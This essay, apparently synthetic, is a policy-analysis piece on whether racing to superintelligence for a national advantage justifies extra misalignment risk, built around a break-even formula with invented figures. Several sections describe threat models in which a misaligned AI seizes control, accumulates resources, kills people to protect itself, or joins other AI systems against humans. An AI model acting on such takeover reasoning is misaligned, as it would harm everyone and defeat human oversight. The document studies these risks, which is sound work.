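# Whether a higher risk of misaligned superintelligence is justified to give some nations a larger share of the future

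## What is being traded, and for whom

Superintelligence means an AI system, or group of systems, far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. The state that builds the first could gain a very large share of the future, meaning control over long-term decisions and resources, including those in space. Rushing to build it raises the risk that it will be misaligned, pursuing goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. A misaligned superintelligence could leave every state, including the one that built it, in control of nothing. Governments and their advisers have to judge whether a larger share can justify a higher risk of that outcome.

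Suppose the United States leads China by, say, nine months, and American developers have a system that can do most AI research by itself. The cautious option is to hold the system at its present level for six months, study how it behaves, work on making its successors do what people intend, and then resume development with a three-month lead. This slows development but lowers the risk. The hasty option is to use the system immediately to build a more capable successor, which would preserve the nine-month lead and might extend it. The developers would be accepting more risk in the hope of gaining a larger share of the future for the United States.

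A lead gives a state extra time, and time it uses for one purpose can't be used for another. In the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, one commenter wants a larger American lead mainly because the United States could then use more of it for safety without needing a foreign government's consent. Another thinks the more realistic choice is between China following six to twelve months behind and following three to six months behind, and doubts that anyone really chooses between American AI and Chinese AI.

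### What haste buys

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to study two states in this position, and they allow three outcomes. In a safe win, a state gets to superintelligence first and keeps it under control. In a safe loss the rival does so, though some benefits may still spill over to the loser. In a catastrophe, control fails and everyone is ruined. Haste moves probability from one outcome to another, as in this example with invented numbers:

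| Outcome (illustration) | Cautious option | Hasty option |
|---|---|---|
| Own state wins, humans keep control | 50% | 65% |
| Rival wins, humans keep control | 45% | 20% |
| AI takeover | 5% | 15% |

AI takeover here means that misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, whether or not they kill everyone. The added risk, written *d*, is the probability of AI takeover under the hasty option minus the probability under the cautious one, which is ten percentage points in the table. Both probabilities must include takeover by any developer's system, because a state that slows down and loses the race to a more careless rival may avoid less risk than it hopes.

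The state has raised its chance of victory by fifteen percentage points and the risk of AI takeover by ten. Its rival's chance of victory has fallen by twenty-five points, and the rival faces the same added risk of takeover. A third country that expects nothing from either winner faces that added risk too, with no compensation. For this reason, Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a harm to everyone, including both the developer and its rival, and allow that harm to exceed the whole value of winning. A model without this allowance would implicitly make the strong assumption that human extinction is no worse than subordination to a foreign power.

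### Why one technology could settle so much

Many inventions have given one country an edge, and the edge has usually faded. Superintelligence might be different because AI systems can help improve AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI assists with research and engineering, the next generation is better at both, and progress may speed up into what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence could then arrive soon after systems that match the most competent people.

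Compounding growth could turn a modest lead into an enormous one. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), imagines an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 per cent. The ratio between them would rise by a quarter each year, so if they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The free world must prevail* (2024), expects superintelligence to have a similar effect on weapons. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could get through decades of military research quickly, and he concludes that states with superintelligence would completely dominate states without it. A lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

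Nobody has shown that such an advantage would appear. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Sceptics about growth add that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. These doubts matter because the trade is a bad one for a state that takes more risk to gain total dominance and gets only a few years of advantage.

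The division of the future depends on who comes first only if the advantage also lasts. Lock-in means that a distribution of power or a set of values becomes practically impossible to change. Human regimes have so far been vulnerable to the death of rulers and the disloyalty of officials. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) thinks that in a world of AI systems and digital people (minds that run as software), a totalitarian regime could entrench itself permanently across large parts of the galaxy. His summary of *Most important century*, the series that includes this essay, allows for a galaxy-wide civilization that is a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. The possible gains and losses in this argument are therefore far larger than those from a century of primacy on Earth.

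All of this assumes that the system does what the winning state wants. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, but Rendall and colleagues explain why this may fail. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems find unintended ways to obtain it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers may learn which goal they have instilled only when circumstances change. Testing is of limited help because leading systems can often tell when they are being tested. A superintelligence could harm people without malice if it needed land, energy or materials that they also need, much as dam builders destroy an anthill in the valley they flood. Rendall and colleagues add that a winning state might replace the present anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, but that the AI itself might sit at the top.

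### Three questions about control

People who say that it matters "who wins" may have any of these in mind:

- How do nations divide control among themselves?
- Is the controlling state a tyranny?
- Are any humans in control at all?

A nation's share of the future is a separate question from whether its people stay free. Two democracies might compete fiercely over how much of the future each will own, with no prospect of tyranny on either side. A democracy might also win the race but lose its own freedom in the process. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a list of ways the next few years could go wrong, has separate entries for losing control to AI and for a few people taking over the United States or another democracy. In the second case, the nation nominally has a large share of the future, but nearly all of its citizens have none. Alexander writes that an uncontrolled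 intelligence explosion is likely to end in "oligarchy or extinction", neither of which is about which country comes first.

The forum thread on China shows this confusion. One commenter attributes about two fifths of the badness of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of takeover and three fifths to a worse future if there is no takeover. Another asked whether "takeover" included the Chinese Communist Party using obedient AI to seize the world, and the first commenter edited the remark to say that it did not. A third participant has seen the same person give takeover risk as the central worry in one setting and Chinese values in another. Both worries may be sound, but the worry about takeover affects the estimate of the added risk, while the worry about Chinese values affects how much added risk a state should accept to keep its rival from winning.

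*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, another forum post, argues that the problem lies less in "Chinese values" than in the system of government the Party has imposed. If that is right, the system that would make a Chinese victory bad could change, and a similar one could develop in another country. Opposition to tyranny therefore supports a larger American share only if the United States is the freer country and would remain so after winning.

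### Two forms of the trade

In the more familiar form, a state takes more risk to gain an advantage for itself. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI*, many people who favour racing grant that the risks are substantial, but think that losing is worse or that an early lead would leave them better placed to deal with the risks.

The other form concerns the countries that are not in the race. The safest-looking arrangement may be a single project, or a pair of powers that police each other and keep everyone else away from the most capable systems. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, expresses the fear that the United States or China, or both together, might use such an arrangement to limit technological progress outside their borders forever. Someone who shares this fear might accept more risk of misalignment to avoid shutting out weaker nations,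 for instance by letting many countries build or hold advanced systems. More developers mean more chances for one to make a fatal mistake, and more pressure on each to keep up.

This second trade has a claim to fairness that national advantage lacks, but it faces the same difficulty, since people gain nothing from an equal share of a future that AI systems control. Fear of exclusion also doesn't have to lead to haste. The cage post treats it as one more reason not to build superintelligence now. A commenter there asked why superintelligence would take orders from humans at all, or care about their political divisions. The post's argument about the division among nations had left out the question of human control, and its author admitted that it should have been more explicit.

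### Competition and caution

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from Karnofsky's 2021 essay, which describes two frames for thinking about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops the technology first, because that affects which governments and companies will make the important decisions and whether they are authoritarian. In the "caution" frame, the main concern is how and when the technology arrives, and many of the worst outcomes come from rushed or reckless development. An action that looks helpful in one frame can look harmful in the other. Speeding up a favoured country's laboratories makes sense in the competition frame, for example, while easing relations with its rival makes sense in the caution frame.

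Karnofsky ranks four outcomes from worst to best: misaligned AI, a scramble among states that already have mature technology, a negotiated division, and a long delay in which humanity reflects before it does anything irreversible. He adds in a footnote that power in the hands of people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI. This exception matters a great deal to anyone who fears a rival's rule more than misaligned AI.

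He also worries that people will overrate competition by default, because helping the good side beat the bad side is more stirring than helping everyone avoid an impersonal disaster, and because people are too confident about which side is good. Still, he puts serious weight on both frames, and he notes that they don't correspond perfectly to going faster or slower. A cautious person might want haste now so that one country gains a clear enough lead to take its time later. A fair comparison therefore has to follow each option all the way to superintelligence, since a state may race early so that it can slow down at the end, or may promise to slow down and then keep racing.

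The two camps differ most in how hard they expect alignment to be. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95 per cent.

Advocates of competition argue that lasting rule by the wrong state is a greater danger than some extra risk of AI takeover, so the better state should hurry. Advocates of caution argue that a share of the future is worthless until someone has solved alignment, so no state should add to the risk of takeover to enlarge its share.

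Aschenbrenner's case for American primacy is close to the first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a clear example of the second. It concedes that its proposed halt would give up the American lead, but argues that racing is even riskier. Some proposals try to avoid the choice. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence.

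A verdict on the trade needs seven judgements:

1. How much added risk could a larger share be worth? The answer is the break-even risk, the added risk at which the cautious and hasty options are equally good by the judge's own values.
2. Does a share have any value before someone has solved alignment?
3. How much risk does haste add?
4. How good or bad would a future under the rival be? The relative worth of that future, *r*, sits on a scale where a future run by one's own side counts 1 and an empty future counts 0. It can be negative.
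5. Would haste actually win the larger share?
6. Who may impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it and may gain nothing from it?
7. Could an agreement between the rivals offer something better than either option?

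## How much added risk a larger share could be worth

Whether haste is worthwhile in the invented table above depends on how someone values the three outcomes. Suppose an adviser values her own side's victory at 1 and AI takeover at 0. The expected value of each option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If she also values a rival's victory at 0, haste raises the expected value from 0.50 to 0.65. If she values it at 0.8, haste lowers the expected value from 0.86 to 0.81. With these probabilities, she should prefer caution once she values a rival's victory above 0.6.

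### The break-even condition

The same comparison works for any numbers. Let *p* be the probability of AI takeover under the cautious option and *d* the added risk, so that the probability under the hasty option is *p* + *d*. Let V₀ be the worth of the future if the state is cautious and there is no takeover, V₁ the worth of the future if it is hasty and there is no takeover, and M the worth of a misaligned outcome. The expected values are:

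- Cautious option: (1 − p)V₀ + pM
- Hasty option: (1 − p − d)V₁ + (p + d)M

Haste is better if the second line is larger than the first. Both lines contain pM, which cancels. Collecting the terms in *d* on one side leaves (1 − p)(V₁ − V₀) > d(V₁ − M). If V₁ exceeds M, dividing by V₁ − M gives the condition for haste:

**d < (1 − p)(V₁ − V₀) / (V₁ − M)**

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. Its numerator is the improvement that haste buys, multiplied by the chance that the cautious option would have avoided takeover. Its denominator is what the state loses if the added risk comes true. (Someone who puts V₁ below M thinks that takeover would be better than the future haste is supposed to secure, and has no reason to want haste for the sake of that future.)

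*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a symmetric race in which leader and follower suffer equally if AI ruins everyone. The harm from ruin, however large, cancels out of the decision to deploy because each side expects to bear it whether it leads or follows. In the break-even formula, this is the case where *d* is zero. On these terms, a state that believes takeover is equally likely whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Caution is therefore justified only if deploying adds to the risk of takeover and takeover would be terrible.

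### An illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 10 per cent, haste raises the state's own share from 50 to 90 per cent, and M is 0. Suppose also that value is proportional to share, so V = s + r(1 − s), where *s* is the state's own share and *r* is the relative worth of a rival's future.

| r | V₀ | V₁ | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | about 64 percentage points |
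| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | about 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.98 | about 7 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The relative worth of the rival's future, *r*, makes so much difference because a larger share only moves resources from one owner to another. In this example, haste transfers 40 per cent of the future, so the gain is 0.4 × (1 − *r*). Takeover destroys both shares. At *r* = 0.8, the state stands to gain 0.08 and to lose 0.98, so the gain must be about twelve times as likely as the loss for haste to be worthwhile.

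Someone who values every nation's future equally sets *r* at 1 and should accept no added risk for a larger share, however large that share is. Someone who sets *r* at −1 thinks an even division is worth nothing, because the rival's half cancels out the good half. For that person, takeover is no worse than the cautious option's best result, so any added risk short of certain takeover is acceptable.

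People who agree about what a rival would do can still disagree about *r*. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* predicts fairly high average welfare under the Chinese Communist Party, but also that such a future would miss far greater value that continued moral progress could have reached. That might put *r* at 0.8 if the future is judged by welfare, but close to 0 if it is judged against the best a liberal society might achieve. The break-even risk is 7 points in the first case and 40 in the second. One commenter there might even slightly prefer a future dominated by the Party, which would put *r* above 1 and make a larger American share a loss.

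Roussel and colleagues use the same quantities in their game between two states. A safe win pays 1, a safe loss pays 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and loss of control costs C. So 1 − W corresponds to *r*, and −C corresponds to M. Suppose that the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels that Roussel and colleagues map. Racing against a rival that has paused then raises a state's chance of coming first from 50 to about 82 per cent, but if it comes first, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. By their formula, the state should still pause if loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.

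If the rival is already racing, that figure rises to about 8.9. A state that pauses alone keeps only an 18 per cent chance of winning and remains exposed to its rival's mistakes. The value of the cautious option therefore depends heavily on what the rival is doing.

### What the formula takes for granted

Nobody knows *p* or *d*. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three commercial laboratories, not nations, and finds that racing gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a common rule on research would reduce it to single digits. That added risk of roughly 70 percentage points is too high to justify haste in any row of the table. But Gan takes the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, says it is not an estimate, and also runs the model at 25 per cent. Someone unsure about *d* can put an average of the plausible values into the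 formula, though the answer will be no more reliable than the guesses it is based on.

The illustration also assumes that a state that avoids takeover is certain to get the larger share. *Against racing to AGI* points out that racing can persuade a rival that it must race too, and both may then face more risk with their shares unchanged. If the state had only an even chance of the larger share, its break-even risk at *r* = 0.8 would fall from about 7 points to about 4. It would fall further if the second half of the cosmos were worth less than the first.

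Finally, the formula puts rule by a foreign power, loss of control and extinction on one scale. Some people will reject this comparison, or will think that a favourable result doesn't entitle anyone to gamble with other people's lives.

The formula takes *M* from the judgement about alignment listed earlier, *p* and *d* from the one about haste, *r* from the one about the rival, and the shares behind V₀ and V₁ from the one about winning. Whose values go into the formula depends on who may impose the risk. An agreement could make the cautious option safer or more generous.

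### Astronomical waste

Many people who think about the long-term future would consider even a seven-point break-even risk far too high. Their argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with the potential lives lost through delay in settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and an advanced civilization could use their energy to support worthwhile lives. If each star could sustain ten billion biological humans, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for more than 10¹³ lives. If minds can run on computers, the figure is about 10²⁹.

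Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can influence lasts for years or decades. By existential risk he means the risk of an event that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing this risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. For a utilitarian who counts all possible lives equally, he simplifies the goal of maximizing expected value to "Minimize existential risk!"

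The break-even formula gives the same result for speed. If moving faster only brought settlement forward by ten years out of a billion, V₁ would exceed V₀ by one part in a hundred million, and the state should accept an added risk of at most about one in a hundred million. The argument also applies to non-utilitarians who think that a large part of what matters adds up across people and does not fade much with time.

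But it compares risk with delay, not with a change in shares. Ten years is a negligible fraction of a billion, whereas 40 per cent of the galaxies is a large fraction of the future, however big that future is. The immense number of possible lives doesn't change this. If M is 0, multiplying both V₀ and V₁ by 10³⁰ leaves the break-even risk the same. To show that tiny changes in existential risk outweigh any change in the division, one must also assume that surviving futures differ little in value.

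### Do surviving futures differ much?

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, examines this extra premise, which it calls Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the view that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. It would support Maxipok, Bostrom's later rule that people pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

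The paper tests the Maxipok rule with a choice about world government. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to 0, but its authoritarian control would make the whole future 5 per cent worse. The government is the better choice under Maxipok, but expected value is higher without it, at 0.99 compared with 0.95. On these numbers, the break-even risk is five percentage points, so accepting one point to keep the better future is worthwhile.

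One possible defence of Dichotomy is that any society above a moral threshold eventually drifts towards the best one. Then *r* would be close to 1 for any tolerable rival. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who finds out what is good and doesn't care, or who makes sure never to find out. Another defence is that value has an upper limit and a modest utopia is already near it, so half the cosmos might be nearly as good as all of it. But a hell ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad, so badness doesn't seem to have a limit. This defence therefore fails if the other half contains great suffering.

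A third defence of Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times better than most others. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on this claim, but argues that Dichotomy would not follow from it. Different groups may control different parts of space, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins, and some may use their territory far better than others. The total value could therefore fall anywhere between nearly nothing and the maximum. The first division might also last, since defending a star system may be much easier than conquering one.

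This supports the argument that shares matter, though it doesn't show that any particular nation should have more. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses "Surviving" for the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" for the expected value of the future if we avoid it. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes an example in which the chance of surviving is 80 per cent and a surviving future achieves on average 10 per cent of what it could. Raising that 10 per cent to 12.5 would do as much good as removing the whole 20 per cent risk. If those figures are roughly right, one's own nation may also be on course to waste most of its share, and improving how it would use that share could be worth more than enlarging it.

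A larger share has value only if there is no takeover, so people who think alignment is very hard should accept less added risk to get one. At *r* = 0.8, the break-even risk is about 7 percentage points if *p* is 10 per cent, about 4 if *p* is 50 per cent, and less than 1 if *p* is 90 per cent. MacAskill similarly concedes, in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that his argument for flourishing gets much weaker for people with a high estimate of doom.

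A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* replies that minimizing existential risk may still be a valuable rule of thumb even if the strict principle is false. That seems right for small or doubtful gains in share, but it is much less persuasive for someone with good grounds to think that the rival's future would be terrible. But the impartiality behind Bostrom's argument means that one can't assign a future a low *r* just because foreigners run it. One needs some reason to expect that the people living in it will be worse off.

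### People who are alive now

A judge with *r* = 1 has no reason to take risks for a larger share, but may have reason to take them for speed. Bostrom already allowed for this in his 2003 paper. On a person-affecting view, which gives weight to people who exist or will exist anyway but not to merely creating new ones, it matters whether people alive now survive long enough to benefit.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by holding their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives people a higher life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. The break-even formula gives the same limit with *p* = 0, V₀ = 40, V₁ = 1,400 and M = 0. If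 superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These figures don't apply to a state choosing between haste and a short pause, because the cautious option also leads to superintelligence. On the same assumptions, about one person in eighty would die during a six-month delay, so avoiding it would be worth roughly one percentage point of added risk. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, the best delay is often a few years, and for many parameter settings he favours moving quickly to advanced capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent can be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. These results don't depend on which nation develops superintelligence first.

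### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Many people distrust expected value reasoning when the stakes are enormous. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting an unimaginably long life.

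Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of huge gains has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory prefers a minute chance of a large enough gain to any certain good. A timid theory sometimes rejects a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Maximizing expected value is reckless whenever value has no upper limit. Philosophers have tried to avoid recklessness by limiting value, allowing aversion to risk, or ignoring very small probabilities, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity also has strange results. For example, it can make today's best choice depend on what happened in remote parts of the universe. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that formal decision theory is a tool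 that fails when values are huge, and that people may set it aside when it does.

These objections are serious when someone wants to spend everything on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of saving the future, but they have much less force when the risks are several per cent. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working on AI safety give answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent when asked for the chance of extinction within a decade, and notes that everyone reasons about probabilities like these in daily life. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the threshold for Pascalian probabilities at about one in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and nobody thinks it is irrational for pilots to train for this. The seven-point break-even risk in the illustration is 70,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold.

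A commenter on that post raises a better objection. He proposes that a probability is suspect when somebody has more or less made it up, whether it is large or small. Estimates of takeover risk are open to this objection. The post's approach would be to discount shaky estimates, perhaps heavily, and then take the adjusted figures at face value. A state that does this has to discount the benefit of haste as well as the risk, because the claim that haste will permanently secure 90 per cent of the galaxies for one nation is at least as speculative as the claim that it will add five percentage points of risk.

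The problem with the devil's trades can still arise at ordinary probabilities, because a state in a race may face the same choice with each new generation of AI. If it accepts a 5 per cent risk of takeover ten times, its chance of avoiding takeover falls to about 60 per cent. An adviser who approves each step separately could therefore accept a total risk that she would have rejected at the start.

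## Whether solving alignment is a precondition for any good outcome

The illustrations above set M, the worth of a misaligned outcome, at 0. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that is roughly right, but they draw a stronger conclusion from it than the break-even formula does. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers who build superintelligence with anything like today's methods will get a misaligned one.
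2. A misaligned superintelligence would take control from humans.
3. The future it controlled would contain little of value.
4. So no nation's share is worth anything unless somebody solves alignment before anybody builds superintelligence.

MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Some people who share this view add that money and political power are now useful only for influencing whether aligned or misaligned superintelligence comes first. They think the people racing to build superintelligence are mistaken, since a misaligned one would kill the racers too, and that the remedy is to persuade them of this.

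In 2022, Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger tried to rate how good or bad possible futures are. Bensinger drew up much of the classification, and Soares supplied odds, which he called "off-the-cuff" and expected to revise. The table shows, as percentages, his odds for outcomes in a world where humans never build superintelligence, greatly enhance their own intelligence, or lose their part of the universe to aliens.

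| Category | Meaning | Soares's odds without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilizations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Much conscious experience, and no worse than an empty universe | 7% |
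| Unconscious Meh | Little or no conscious experience, and no worse than an empty universe | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 |

Soares thinks Strong Utopia is almost certain if humans manage to aim superintelligence at what they would ideally want. If the superintelligence is misaligned, he gives about 90 per cent to a universe that largely lacks conscious experience and 10 per cent to one that is good on balance. He expects misaligned AI to do much worse with the universe than a random alien species would, because aliens would have evolved, as humans did, and so might care about some of the same things. Developers train AI systems to be capable as quickly as possible, and the resulting goals could be almost anything. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, an accident of training gives the AI a goal that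 it can satisfy most efficiently by filling space with tiny molecular shapes.

### Taking control

How likely developers are to build a misaligned superintelligence is a separate question from what it would do next. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two ways superhuman AI could end human control. It might destroy humanity quickly, or it might slowly accumulate power and resources because it is better at getting them. The arguments for both routes have gaps. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke a similar argument into six premises. Because he had some doubt about each, he estimated only about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later, he had raised his estimate to over 10 per cent.

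Carlsmith has since described a misaligned AI as choosing between trying to seize power and settling for the best alternative that leaves humans in charge. Its choice depends on what it wants, but also on how likely it is to succeed and what it could get by cooperating. An AI with strange goals but little chance of seizing power might reasonably cooperate.

Perhaps only another superintelligence can restrain a superintelligence. People would then have to rely on a group of AI systems not to join forces against them or harm them while fighting one another. A longer period with systems near the human level would give people more chances to study AI and prepare. One commenter on *The Problem* thinks a three-year period like this would make AI takeover about three times less likely.

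The claim that misalignment leads to takeover is much more convincing for a system that suddenly surpasses all others than for one with many near-equals. That should worry advocates of haste, because a state that immediately uses its best system to build a better one is trying to cause such a jump. Advocates who hope that existing institutions and other AI systems will contain a misaligned superintelligence have a reason to go more slowly.

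### Survival after a takeover

An AI takeover might not kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that about half of the people now alive would die, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. The biggest danger is industrial expansion, because an AI with no interest in people might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and preserving the whole Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a slight concern for people, perhaps picked up in training, might therefore be enough to save them. Other civilizations might also offer the AI something in return for sparing people.

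A reader of the *Notes* objects that a billionth of the reachable universe is still a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than one per cent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it and still prefer one more galaxy of whatever it likes best. The reply is that some kinds of concern don't work this way. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, and an AI might have some of the same respect for those who already exist. Soares doubts this, because he expects training to distort any weak preference about humans and thinks that people as they are now would probably not be what the AI liked best.

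Takeover itself could also be deadly. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would be at risk from sabotage or a rival AI, and might kill large numbers of people to protect itself. Human coups are often bloodless, but their leaders usually want a population to rule, and an AI might not need one.

This disagreement matters greatly to anyone who hopes to survive, but it hardly affects the value of a nation's share. The *Notes* and Soares agree that humans would lose control of the future even if they survived. Soares compares their position, at best, to that of zoo animals. Some people expect survivors to live comfortably on a tiny fraction of the universe's resources, since a superintelligence that had decided to keep them would gain nothing by treating them badly. Even then, nations would have only that fraction to divide, if the AI let them divide it at all.

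### The worth of an AI's own future

If the AI systems that took over were conscious and led happy lives, then on a strictly impartial view it shouldn't matter that they weren't human. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that a total utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being no matter who has it, has no clear reason to expect unaligned AIs to do worse than aligned ones. The argument depends largely on whether unaligned AIs would be less likely than aligned ones to be conscious or to create conscious beings. Its conclusion doesn't apply to people who care mainly about preserving the human species or about those alive now.

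Soares thinks consciousness is an accident of human evolution. He is about 90 per cent confident that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious, though his model of consciousness is incomplete, as is everyone else's. Even if the AIs were conscious, well-being might be scarce. Critics of the impartial argument point out that most of the value in a very large future would come from beings created deliberately because their lives were good. Workers that an AI creates for economic reasons would be far fewer, and their lives might be no better than the work required. The value of such a future therefore depends on whether the AI would want to create good lives, and training gives little reason to expect that it would.

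People who care most about preventing suffering may see little difference between human-controlled and uncontrolled AI. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* cites an estimate by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, that human-controlled advanced AI has only a 52 per cent chance of leading to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. An AI that fills space with unconscious molecular shapes causes no suffering there, whereas humans with superintelligence might create vast numbers of minds and neglect them. Someone who agrees with Tomasik has little reason to give up much for either a larger share of the future for some nations or a lower risk of AI takeover.

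### Partial misalignment

Misalignment might also come in degrees. In a discussion of *p utopia is more important than p doom*, one participant argues that an AI with partly utilitarian values could produce a future only a few times less valuable than a fully utilitarian AI would. If the partly utilitarian AI spent a quarter of its resources on things worth having, a utilitarian might set M at 0.25.

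That calculation adds up the value of separate resources. Forethought considers the possibility that value is instead a product of several factors, so that a bad score on any one ruins the whole. Suppose a good future depends on ten things and an AI gets nine of them exactly right. The result is at least nine tenths as good as it could be if value is a sum, but worth nothing if value is a product and the AI scores zero on the tenth thing, such as consciousness. Getting each of the ten things 90 per cent right would leave only about 35 per cent of the value if value is a product. The same arithmetic applies to futures that humans control, including those run by one's own government.

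AI takeover may also be partial. Carlsmith considers the case in which misaligned systems ally with some humans. If those humans keep a meaningful share of the power to steer the future, he doesn't count the outcome as full AI takeover, though it could be very bad in other ways.

The table shows how the break-even added risk changes with M in the earlier illustration, where haste raises a state's own share from 50 to 90 per cent and the cautious option already carries a 10 per cent risk of takeover.

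| M (illustration) | Break-even risk if r = 0.8 | Break-even risk if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | about 5 percentage points | about 26 |
| 0 | about 7 | 40 |
| 0.1 | about 8 | 45 |
| 0.3 | about 11 | 60 |

An adviser can use the formula without settling whether a misaligned AI would spare a few million people, because small changes in M make little difference. But she does need to know what she values. If she cares mostly about people alive now, the possible survival of half of them could raise M considerably, whereas if she cares about what happens to the galaxies, saving the Earth might add only about a billionth to M. It would be inconsistent to use the first standard for M and the second for the value of her country's share.

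I would leave M near 0 for a judge of the second kind.

The case for a much higher value depends on AI systems happening to want good lives for others, and nobody has given a strong reason to expect that they will.

### Good futures without solved alignment

The claim that alignment is a precondition for any good outcome is harder to defend than the claim that M is low. Soares's own odds give an 82 per cent chance of one of his two utopias if humans keep their part of the universe and never build superintelligence. He would still regard that outcome as a tragedy, because he thinks aligned superintelligence could do better by orders of magnitude. He also expects aliens or their AI to overpower unaided humans eventually, which cuts the chance of either utopia to about 18 per cent. But he thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away, so the threat from them is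 no argument against waiting a century to build superintelligence.

Carlsmith has a useful way of separating the possibilities. His concern is with superintelligent agents, meaning systems that understand their situation, plan far ahead and have vastly superhuman abilities. He distinguishes three ways of escaping a bad takeover by them:

- **Avoiding the problem:** nobody builds such agents.
- **Handling the problem:** somebody builds them and prevents a bad takeover, with or without getting the main benefits of superintelligence.
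- **Solving the problem:** somebody builds them, prevents a bad takeover, gets the main benefits, and can obtain a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves.

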